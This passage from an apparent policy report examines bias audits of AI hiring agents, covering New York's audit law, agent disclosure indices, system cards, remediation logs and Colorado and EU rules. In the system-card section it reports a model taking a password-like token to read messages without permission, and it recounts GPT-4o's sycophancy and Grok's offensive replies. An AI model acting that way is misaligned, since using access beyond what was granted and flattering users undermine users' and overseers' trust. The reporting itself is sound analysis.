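Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records, and the researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. An applicant could learn nothing about the tool from some of the test data. One auditor gave invented applicants scores from a random-number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

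Real records caused a different problem, because auditors may pool data from several employers, which can hide a disparity. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools made by the video-interview company HireVue, and these reports appeared to include results from the same calculations. Gerchick and colleagues call such repeated results "silent duplicates". A JetBlue applicant may therefore have been reading results based partly on applicants to Citizens, a bank. The researchers couldn't establish the cause of every duplicate, and some may be coincidences.

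At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The Cornell students' much lower figure, nine in 386, counts individual ratios rather than audits. An audit can contain 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and fourteen combinations. If each ratio independently had the students' 2.3% chance of being low, about 42% of such audits would still contain at least one low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also had more audits, and later ones. All of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results that contained a low ratio, a non-white group had been selected less than four-fifths as often as white applicants, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

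More than half of the audits (54%) had a ratio above one. This should be impossible, since the law compares each group with the most successful one. Auditors had interpreted the rule differently, and often disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. They are also allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so they often reported nothing about Native Americans or Pacific Islanders.

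The missing information about applicants' race and sex matters most, because it could change the ratios that auditors did publish. To find out by how much, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme results possible. If s of a group's n known applicants were selected, and x applicants didn't give their race, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

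Suppose the supermarket's agent selects 250 of 500 applicants from group A and 90 of 200 from group B, a ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants left the question blank. If all of them belong to group B and the agent rejected them all, group B's rate falls to 90/300, or 30%, and the ratio to 0.6. If the agent instead selected them all, group B's rate rises to 63% and the ratio to 1.27. The published ratio of 0.9 therefore doesn't show which group the agent selected at a higher rate.

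When the researchers assumed that everyone who left the question blank belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. They concede that this assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that those people were spread across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors could narrow the range with information they already have, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. The supermarket doesn't know the race of the 100 people, but it knows how many of them its agent selected. Suppose the agent selected 40 and rejected 60. In the worst case for group B, the group includes all 60 rejected people and none of the 40 selected, so its selection rate is 90/260. In the best case, it includes only the 40 selected people, so its rate is 130/240. With group A's rate held at 50%, the ratio lies between 0.69 and 1.08.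 This range is still wide, but an employer could publish it with almost no extra work.

Some companies made strong claims based on these documents. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the published version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another published a dashboard, based entirely on test data, that showed every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

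Tools were also hard to follow over time. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some successors seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier reports. Several employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. Somebody took down one report before the researchers had saved a proper copy. They recommend a public archive run by the city, with a version number for each tool.

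### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17 possible violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, lists these as concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt have a stake in the matter because they write for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits and produced all the ones in which Gerchick and colleagues found silent duplicates. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, gives the same figures.

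The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The count of 17 possible violations therefore leaves out employers that posted no audit, which are probably the larger problem.

The department relied mainly on complaints, which were hard to file. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report an employer's use of a hiring tool, operators misdirected 75% of the calls, and those complaints never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also rarely know that a tool has scored them, so even a perfect helpline would probably have received few complaints. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and didn't have the resources to do more, but it was unlikely to see such evidence while it relied on complaints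 that didn't reach it.

*Null Compliance* says the law doesn't allow the department to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it does and that the department rarely used this power. The department could at least check whether an audit on a public website meets the rules, though it might find it harder to make an employer hand over an audit that was never posted.

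The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. The changes it agreed to should help it catch bad audits but will do much less about missing ones.

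New York City has since ordered more research through *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which calls for a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. There is a similar gap for city agencies' own software. A separate state audit found in September that the city relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual list, published in March, documented a record number of tools. Illinois has chosen notices instead of published audits. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 give employers there new duties to tell people about AI in employment decisions and forbid discriminatory uses of it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

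### What developers publish about agents

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, who usually buy their software from someone else. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers what developers disclose. It records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used general-purpose agents, based on public documents up to the end of 2025 and not on tests of the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of them sent substantive comments.

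Eight of the 45 facts concern safety, including internal safety evaluations, outside testing, technical safeguards and known incidents. That makes 240 entries across the 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat agents with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
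| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The business agents are the most relevant to the supermarket, because companies use them to automate work such as personnel, sales and customer support. Their developers mostly describe safety in terms of data security and compliance certificates, and often leave safeguards to the customer. A data security certificate is useful, but it doesn't cover whether Mohammed gets the same score as Matthew.

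Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card for the agent itself rather than just its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The paper mentions two elsewhere, so the count may depend on what qualifies. Tools, memory and retrieved documents can each add bias that a test of the model alone would miss. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT Agent for fairness, so developers can run such tests on a complete agent.

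These figures are at best a rough guide to hiring agents. The index leaves out agents built for a single field, so it wouldn't cover a specialised recruiting agent, and none of its eight safety facts is specifically about bias. An empty entry means the researchers found no public information. The developer may still share test results with customers under a confidentiality agreement, in which case the supermarket's lawyers could see them but its job applicants couldn't.

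Developers of the underlying models have also become less open by one measure. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates disclosure out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to new questions and newly included companies rather than developers becoming less open.

### Bias in system cards

The large AI companies publish long system cards, but bias takes up a small part of them. One Anthropic card has about six pages on bias, divided between political even-handedness, the BBQ question benchmark and election integrity. Only BBQ compares demographic groups, and a model can do well on it and still make biased decisions. The model does not have to choose between job applicants, borrowers or patients in any of the three tests.

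OpenAI uses a different test. Its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on "first-person fairness", which means fairness to the person using the chatbot. A tester might check whether a model gives worse career advice to a user called Lakisha than to one called Emily. The GPT-5.6 card, published in July, has one page on the same test, followed by more than fifteen pages on biological and cybersecurity risks. The test is sensible for a chatbot, but at the supermarket the user is the recruiter, and Mohammed is the applicant whose file she gives the agent. The agent could treat all recruiters equally and still mark him down.

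The September card for GPT-6 Astra has no main section on bias, and none of the seven points OpenAI lists as most important about the launch is about bias. This doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped running the test. Its priorities are understandable, since it had just concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance, but a company choosing a model for hiring needs information about bias.

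In the same card, OpenAI reports in detail on misaligned behaviour, which it considers a serious risk. To look for it, OpenAI reran 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks with Astra and with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. OpenAI describes four of Astra's failures, including one in which the model took a password-like token from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. It says the results apply better to use within OpenAI than to use by customers. It also gives findings from two outside testers, with their limitations. One of them, Apollo Research, had only three days to test and warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence either way.

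A section on bias could follow the same pattern and report the number of matched profiles, the gap for each group, several real failures and an outside tester's doubts. The tests would also have to use tasks like those that deployers give the model, though a developer can't foresee them all.

### Objections to publishing more

Developers often object that detailed reports would reveal trade secrets. This is a fair reason to withhold a model's weights or the exact instructions that an agent uses to score people, since applicants would start writing CVs to match the instructions. But most of the ten items above are results, and a competitor can't copy an agent from its impact ratio or the number of profiles in a test. An auditor who needs to see more can do so without publishing it. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that developers let auditors run any test they like through a controlled connection,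 without showing them the model's weights.

Developers may also train their models to pass any test they publish. Even without a change to the model, an auditor can try several data sets or metrics and report the most flattering result, which some researchers call "discrimination-hacking". A company can reduce the first risk by describing its test method but keeping some cases secret. When OpenAI tested how well Astra resists attempts to get around its safeguards, half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train the model. To reduce the second risk, the auditor can choose the data and metric before seeing any results and publish that choice with a date.

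Employers' stronger objection is that an honest report may be used against them in court. Local Law 144 does not protect them if they publish a bad ratio. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege. This is prudent for employers, and the Workday plaintiffs have already been refused bias-testing data on grounds of privilege. But if every company does this, the public will never see the most careful tests.

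Legislators could protect companies that publish their results promptly and fix what they find. But this would take evidence away from people like Mohammed, who already have very little. A narrower rule might work better, such as one that lowers the fine for a company that publishes a fault but still lets victims sue.

Critics of audits make the opposite complaint, that a company can use a weak audit as cover. The green dashboard and the auditor who never published a failing result are evidence for this. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and to name the people who reviewed the results and decided what to change. They would also require auditors to follow published rules for deciding whether a tool passes. They admit that adopting all ten of their recommendations would probably not be enough, because employers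 could still shop around for a lenient auditor.

Even the weak audits that employers published have had one clear benefit, because without them nobody outside the companies would have known about the random scores, duplicated results or missing data.

### Who should disclose and who should test

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against setting fixed targets, such as an impact ratio of 0.8, for a general-purpose model. The developer can't know every task people will use the model for, and a target that suits hiring may make no sense for medical advice. The paper recommends disclosing how the system was put together and where its parts came from, and evaluating it under different designs and inputs, so that people who know the context can decide what is fair.

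One way to apply this is for developers to disclose and deployers to test. The developer would tell the supermarket which model the agent uses, what it did and didn't test, and when anything changes. The supermarket would test the finished agent with its own job description, notes and cut-off, and publish the results. This fits what Karvonen and Marks found, since a developer can't test in advance for racial gaps that appear only when a customer adds its own company details.

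The weakness of leaving testing to deployers is that many can't do it. A chain that receives 4,000 job applications can afford a few hundred test runs and someone to interpret them, but a dentist hiring one receptionist can't. The developer also has evidence that no single customer has, such as complaints from hundreds of employers about the same fault. If the developer only disclosed and never tested, each customer would have to discover that fault separately.

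The developer should therefore test the configurations its customers use most and give customers a set of matched profiles to run on their own configurations. It should also report results separately for each customer with enough applicants. The supermarket would still have to test its own changes. If its published report named the developer's model version and the date of the last test, readers could at least see whether the model had changed since that test.

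## Remediation logs and what they must record

Suppose the supermarket chain's next test shows that its agent does mark down applicants like Mohammed. Somebody then has to find the cause, change something and check that the change worked. Months later, an applicant's lawyer, a new recruiter or the developer may want to know what happened. They can find out from a remediation log, which links a detected fault to its cause, the change made, the retest and the redress given.

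Companies keep other records that overlap with a remediation log. An event log automatically records what the agent did, for example that it read Mohammed's file on 3 September, retrieved two notes and returned a score of 71. A changelog lists the differences between versions, but usually omits the reasons for them and who the old version harmed. An incident report describes one event for managers, a regulator or the public, often before anyone knows whether the fix worked. A company could keep all three and still not know whether Mohammed was reconsidered.

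### The fields, with an invented entry

Remediation logs have no single standard format. The table lists twelve fields that a later reader would need. The right-hand column is an invented entry for the supermarket's agent.

| Field | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Who or what found the fault, when, and in which version | Quarterly matched-profile test of version 4.0, 14 September 2026 |
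| Evidence | Cases and figures, with uncertainty | 200 applications, six groups, three runs each, profile search off. South Asian men's names scored 3.0 points below white men's (95% interval 2.5 to 3.5) |
| Severity | The harm, on a scale fixed in advance | High. At the cut-off of 72, the share who get an interview falls from 19.1% to 10.6% |
| People affected | How many, and how the company worked it out | 46 of 3,283 rejected applicants, from rescoring every file under a reference name |
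| Cause | The faulty component, and how sure the company is | Notes on earlier hires name 30 successful managers, none of them South Asian. This explains about 1.8 points of the gap |
| Interim measure | What protected people in the meantime | From 15 September, a recruiter reads every application scoring 69 to 71 (about 450 a round) |
| Change made | Exactly what changed, and the new version number | Version 4.1, with no names in the notes |
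| Retest | Same measure on new cases, against a limit set in advance | 200 new applications, October: gap of 1.2 points (0.7 to 1.7). Limit: whole interval below 1 point. Failed |
| Side effects | What else moved | Other groups' averages moved by less than 0.5 points. Agreement with store managers' blind grades did not change |
| Approval | Who accepted the change, and on what grounds | Head of recruitment, 20 October, as an improvement on 4.0 and not a full repair |
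| Notice and redress | What affected people heard and received | Letters to all 46 on 26 October, offering an interview for the next vacancy. 29 accepted |
| Closure | The condition for closing, and whether the agent meets it | Open. The developer is investigating the other 1.2 points, and the recruiter's check continues |

The interim measure covers scores from 69 to 71 because a three-point penalty can change the outcome only for those applicants. Someone who scored 68 would have reached only 71 without the penalty.

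The number of people affected is the hardest figure to get right. Complaints are an unreliable measure, since Mohammed doesn't know that Matthew scored 74. Rescoring every rejected file under another name gives a much better count, but the agent's scores vary from run to run, so the chain has to average several runs and will still misclassify some people near the cut-off. The count also leaves out anyone who lost points for something other than a name, such as working nine years in a family grocery.

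The entry stays open because the agent failed the retest, even though the change removed more than half of the gap. A company will be tempted to close an entry as soon as it has changed something. If the chain had chosen its limit after seeing the result, it could easily have set it at two points and closed the entry.

Redress is also easy to leave out, because fixing the agent helps only future applicants. In 2023 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 people in all. Deleting the age rule would not have compensated them. The software applied a fixed rule and was not a language-model agent. One applicant uncovered the rule by applying twice with different birth dates.

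### Finding the cause by replaying a case

To find out which component caused a fault, the chain can run an ablation. It first replays the same cases unaltered, because a fault that doesn't recur may have been noise or may have depended on something missing from the event log. It then removes or replaces one component at a time, keeps everything else fixed and measures the gap again. The entry above is based on these invented results.

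| Component changed | Gap between the groups, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Language model replaced by its previous version | 2.9 |
| Culture statement removed | 2.7 |
| Notes on earlier hires removed | 1.2 |
| Memory of the recruiter cleared | 3.1 |

Each gap has a margin of error of about 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two gaps has a margin of about 0.5 × √2, or 0.7 points. Removing the notes changed the gap by 1.8 points, which is clearly more than noise. The other differences are too small to interpret, so the chain shouldn't conclude that the culture statement contributed 0.3 points.

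Changing one component at a time can miss a cause when another component has the same effect. If the notes and the culture statement both describe the same kind of manager, removing either one may leave the gap intact, and only removing both would reveal the cause. Components can also cause a fault only in combination. Testing every combination of four components takes 16 tests of 3,600 runs each, or 57,600 runs. Testing each component alone and then the most suspicious pairs takes fewer runs, as does starting with a bare agent and adding components until the gap appears.

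The event log should hold everything needed to replay the agent's decision, including the retrieved text, the tools' replies, the full instructions and the exact model version. It should store the retrieved text itself rather than a link, because the linked document may later be edited. The US standards agency NIST suggests preserving materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review whenever an organisation bypasses or deactivates an AI system. NIST's *Manage*, part of a voluntary playbook on AI risk, also points out that poor documentation of other companies' pre-trained models hinders the search for root causes. If the developer retires the model, nobody may be able to repeat the decision, so the chain's contract should require notice before the developer withdraws a version.

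### What each fix can do and what it can break

Changing the agent's instructions is quick, inexpensive and easy to reverse. It works best when an instruction caused the fault. Adding an instruction against discrimination is much less dependable, since Karvonen and Marks still found gaps with four such instructions in place. In the triage study by Young and Matthews, telling the models to ignore demographics made some of them much less consistent. An instruction that fixes one fault can create another, so the retest has to cover more than the original complaint.

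**Data sources.** The chain could correct the notes, remove prejudiced memories or hide the applicant's name from the part of the agent that does the scoring. These repairs change what the agent reads, so they don't rely on it following an instruction to be fair. In the memory experiments by Ma and colleagues, a second agent that labelled prejudiced memories usually worked far better than an instruction to stay neutral. But removing data can also remove useful information. If the chain deleted all its notes, the agent might no longer know that rural stores need managers who can drive a van.

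Removing the obvious clues to a group may also leave less obvious ones. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested a method that rescores each person after setting protected attributes and their close proxies to the values of the favoured group. For a person x, the shift is

Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

where s(x) is the original score and s(x′) is the score after the substitution. A negative shift means that those characteristics cost the person points. If the two scores also fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, they changed the decision.

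Correcting the decisions that Barach's method flagged raised the impact ratio substantially but did not make the groups' selection rates equal. Features that the method treats as merit, such as education and working hours, were correlated with group membership. The data were American census records and criminal-risk records, not applications to a language-model agent. The same difficulty would probably arise at the supermarket, where career history can suggest a person's background even without a name.

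Usually only the developer can retrain the model. Retraining can change associations that the chain's own edits leave in place, but it is slow and its side effects are hard to predict. Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that further training on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken a model's safeguards. Reversing the training stage that widened the age gap in Bone and colleagues' study, for example, would also have made that model worse at matching people to jobs. Karvonen and Marks's correction to models' internal activity avoids retraining, but the chain couldn't apply it either.

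An output filter is a program that checks each reply and blocks the bad ones. It works for faults that are visible in a single reply, such as advice to stop taking prescription medicine. It can't detect Mohammed's 71, because a polite rejection looks the same whether or not it is fair. Filters also block good replies. Suppose the agent sends 200,000 replies a year, of which 200 are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It would stop 190 harmful replies and nearly 4,000 acceptable ones. The log should record both counts, because applicants who get no answer are also worse off.

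Many companies respond to a fault by adding a human reviewer, but people tend to follow the software. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Reviewers should be harder to sway if they read the file before seeing the AI's score and don't see the candidate's name.

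Reviewers also need to check the files most likely to contain unfair decisions. In Barach's test on the census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the people whom protected characteristics had pushed below the cut-off, while choosing files by group membership found 6%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Barach used the same rescoring to rank people and to decide who counted as harmed. They show that a company can direct reviewers to decisions that are unfair by its own test, but not that the test finds everyone who deserved a better decision.

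Withdrawing the agent, by switching it off or going back to an earlier version, stops the new fault fastest, but it also brings back whatever was wrong before. If the supermarket's recruiters read all 4,000 applications at five minutes each, the work would take 333 hours. Human recruiters also have biases, as the experiment with Emily and Lakisha showed. NIST recommends planning redundant or backup systems and setting criteria for putting a repaired system back into use. Without such a plan, a manager with forty vacancies to fill will be reluctant to turn the agent off.

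### What Colorado requires

A short section of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) may be the closest US state law comes to requiring remediation logs. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Deployers must keep, for at least three years after each decision, the records reasonably necessary to show compliance. These records "may include, as applicable" version identifiers, changelogs and "documentation of material mitigation changes".

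Because "may include" is weak wording, the act doesn't clearly require a supermarket that changed its notes to reduce a bias to record the cause, the retest or the number of people affected, though it would be wise to document the change. The act doesn't require the bias test either. The developer's duty is somewhat firmer. Its records must include version identifiers, changelogs and the notices of material updates that it sends to deployers, and it must keep them for at least three years.

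Rejected applicants get more specific rights. Within 30 days, the chain must give Mohammed a plain-language description of the decision and the agent's part in it, with instructions for finding out more. He can ask the chain to correct factual errors in his data, but the act doesn't require anyone to correct a score. He can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the result and must look at the available primary evidence, not simply default to the agent's output.

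Draft rules would make that review a better source of evidence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would give a deployer 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to answer it. If the system may have malfunctioned, the review could include correcting it and making the decision again. The deployer would have to keep a record of who the reviewer was, what evidence and training they had, whether they changed the result, and why. The rules would prohibit using automated tools to help with the review.

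Under the same draft, the notice would have to include any score that was a main reason for the refusal. Mohammed would learn that he got 71, but not that Matthew got 74. If the chain discovered the fault months later, the act would not require it to write to him again. The letters to the 46 people in the invented entry go beyond what Colorado requires.

The 2024 act that this one replaced would have required deployers to tell the attorney general within 90 days of finding that their systems had caused discrimination. Developers would have had a similar duty to report known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. The legislature repealed these duties before they took effect, along with requirements for impact assessments and risk-management policies, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*. The reports would have given the state a list of known faults.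 Under the new act, the attorney general will mostly have to learn of faults from complaints or by requesting records.

The department issued a revised draft of the rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, where business groups objected to the tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. The attorney general has to adopt a final version by 1 January.

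A lawsuit may also delay enforcement. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. On 27 April, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) approved a pause on enforcement that also covers any replacement act passed in the same legislative session. The attorney general can't investigate or punish violations that occur before or within 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the pause was still in force on 8 October.

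The timing of that ruling is unclear because xAI's filing deadline is ambiguous. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) put it at 11 June, 28 days after the governor signed the new act. But the order can also mean 28 days after the state adopts final rules. If the state adopted them on 31 December, xAI could wait until 28 January to file, and the pause would cover at least the act's first weeks. xAI's case may be weaker against the new act, which drops the duty of care that the Justice Department attacked.

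Even after the pause, a company will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general sues. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that the department has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. So a deployer that keeps poor records in early 2027 faces little risk of a penalty. Its greater risk is a discrimination lawsuit, which the pause doesn't affect.

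California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They require companies to offer people either a way to opt out or a human appeal (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer can avoid this requirement if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination. To rely on that exception, an employer would need evidence that the tool doesn't discriminate, which a log of tests and repairs could provide.

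### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes much fuller duties on high-risk AI, which includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, but those duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to the supermarket's agent.

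| Duty | Who has it | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Developer and deployer | The system must record events automatically. Each company keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Developer and deployer | The developer collects and analyses data on how the system performs in use. The deployer watches its operation |
| Corrective action | Developer | Fix, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and tell deployers |
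| Suspension | Deployer | Stop using a system that may present a serious risk, and tell the developer and the authorities |
| Serious-incident report | Mainly the developer | Tell the authorities within 15 days at most, or sooner for deaths and some other cases |

Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination in hiring could qualify even if nobody was physically injured. The developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. It may send an incomplete report first. In the invented entry, the developer would have to tell the authorities long before the October retest.

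The Act also requires a developer to investigate after a serious incident and, to protect the evidence, to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could conflict with the duty to correct a fault immediately. In practice, the developer can address this by saving a complete copy of the faulty version before changing anything, and replaying the chain requires that copy anyway.

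Keeping logs for six months may not be enough. An applicant who complains in the eighth month could find that the company has deleted the record of the decision, perhaps because data-protection law discourages keeping personal data longer. Colorado's three-year retention period is better for the applicant, although the state's act doesn't expressly require the company to keep what the agent read.

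### Voluntary guidance

NIST comes closer to describing a remediation log than Colorado does. It advises organisations to find root causes, document negative impacts, catalogue failed designs and record the risks that remain after a fix. It also suggests sharing errors and near misses with incident databases and with organisations that use similar systems. This guidance is voluntary, and NIST is revising the framework it is based on.

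ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, is voluntary, but a company that wants a certificate has to satisfy an auditor. When the company finds a "nonconformity" (a failure to meet a requirement), it must correct the failure and deal with the consequences. It must then decide whether to remove the cause, check whether similar failures exist elsewhere and review whether its action worked. It has to keep evidence of the failure, what it did and the results.

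This covers most of the fields in the table, though it doesn't specifically require redress for each person. Its weakness is that it relies on the word "requirement". If the supermarket had never set a limit on the gap between groups, and no law clearly set one, an auditor might not treat a three-point gap as a nonconformity.

### Two public accounts

Companies rarely publish remediation logs, but two developers gave unusually detailed accounts of faults in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains why the company withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. xAI posted a thread on X about the events of 8 July 2025, when its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in replies to users. Both companies wrote for the public, so it would be unfair to expect every detail, but the comparison shows which fields they left empty.

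| Field | OpenAI on GPT-4o | xAI on Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | User feedback and internal signals in the two days after release | xAI noticed "undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July |
| Evidence | A description of the behaviour, without rates | A description, without a count of the posts |
| Severity | Names risks to mental health, among others, but gives no rating | Calls the behaviour "horrific", but gives no rating |
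| People affected | No figure | No figure |
| Cause | Several training changes that together encouraged flattery | A code update that brought back old instructions |
| Interim measure | New instructions late on 27 April | Grok's replies on X switched off on 8 July |
| Change made | Return to the earlier version, over about 24 hours | Old code deleted and the system restructured |
| Retest | No results | Says it simulated the threads that had set off the replies, but gives no results |
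| Side effects | Says it managed the rollback to avoid new problems, but reports no check | None mentioned |
| Approval | Admits launching although some testers felt the model was slightly off | Doesn't say who approved the update |
| Notice and redress | Public explanation, no individual redress | Public apology, no individual redress |
| Closure | A list of planned improvements | New instructions published, but no test for closing the matter |

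OpenAI's account is most useful for explaining how the update was approved. Standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, so managers approved it despite testers' unease. OpenAI admitted that this was the wrong decision and that it had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It was less certain about the cause. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened another signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no replay that separated the effects of each change.

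xAI did run that kind of experiment. It removed lines from Grok's instructions to see which ones produced the offensive replies, and it identified three. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The company also gave precise times, which show that the faulty code was live for about 16 hours.

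xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. That is only partly convincing. The instructions clearly set off the behaviour, but another model might have ignored them or refused. xAI could have tested this by giving the same lines and threads to a different model, and it reported no such test.

The Grok case also shows why log entries should refer to earlier ones. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and promised stricter review of such changes and a round-the-clock monitoring team. Less than two months later, unwanted instructions reached users again. In its July account, xAI didn't say whether the new team noticed the problem or why the stricter review didn't prevent it. A log with a closure field would have required someone to check whether the May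 measures worked.

Neither company tried to estimate how many people its fault had harmed. That would have been difficult for OpenAI, because flattery harms people in ways the company can't easily see. It would have been easier for xAI, since Grok's posts were public and some attacked people by name.

### Privacy, legal risk and cost

A remediation log can itself put applicants at risk, because it may hold CVs, health information and guesses about their race. Most of the log doesn't need this information. The chain found its fault, located the cause and ran the retest with invented applications, which it can keep indefinitely. It needs real files only to work out who was affected, and contact details only until those people have been reconsidered. It could store the files separately under code numbers and delete them on a fixed date, but deleting them too early may destroy the only evidence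 an applicant has.

Companies worry more about lawsuits. An entry that reads "South Asian men scored 3.0 points lower" would help a plaintiff, and an entry that stays open for a year would look worse. In the US, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence offers some protection because a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the defendant was at fault. But many courts don't extend this to the investigation that led to the repair, so a court might exclude the repair but admit the analysis behind it.

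Having lawyers direct the work may keep more of it confidential, as Workday's case showed. But engineers may then be unable to use the findings freely, and the company can't easily cite them in its own defence. A reasonable compromise is to record measurements, changes and dates in the log and keep legal advice in a separate document. For example, staff would write that the gap was 3.0 points, and lawyers would discuss whether that was unlawful.

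A log can also help the company that keeps it. In a Colorado discrimination case, fault is divided between developer and deployer according to their share of the blame. The invented entry attributes 1.8 points of the gap to the chain's own notes, which hurts the chain, but it shows that 1.2 points remained after the chain removed the names. Without those replays, the chain would have little evidence that part of the fault might lie with the developer. The Colorado draft gives deployers another reason to investigate, because a deployer that can't accurately explain the main reasons for a refusal would break the disclosure rule.

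The computing cost is modest for a large employer. The invented investigation needs 3,600 runs for the first test, 18,000 for the five replays and 3,600 for the retest. Rescoring 3,283 rejected files under two names, five times each, takes another 32,830. At an assumed five cents each, these roughly 58,000 runs would cost about $2,900. Staff time would cost much more, especially for the recruiter who reads 450 extra applications in every round.

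Small employers have a stronger case. Colorado's act has no exemption for size, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, so it also covers a dentist hiring one receptionist. Crenshaw complains that the state has published no estimate of what its rules would cost businesses, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. A delay would help companies prepare, but a dentist still couldn't run thousands of replays. The developer could do most of that work once and send the results to all its customers. The dentist would then need to record only which version the practice used, what the developer reported, whom the fault affected and what the practice did for them.
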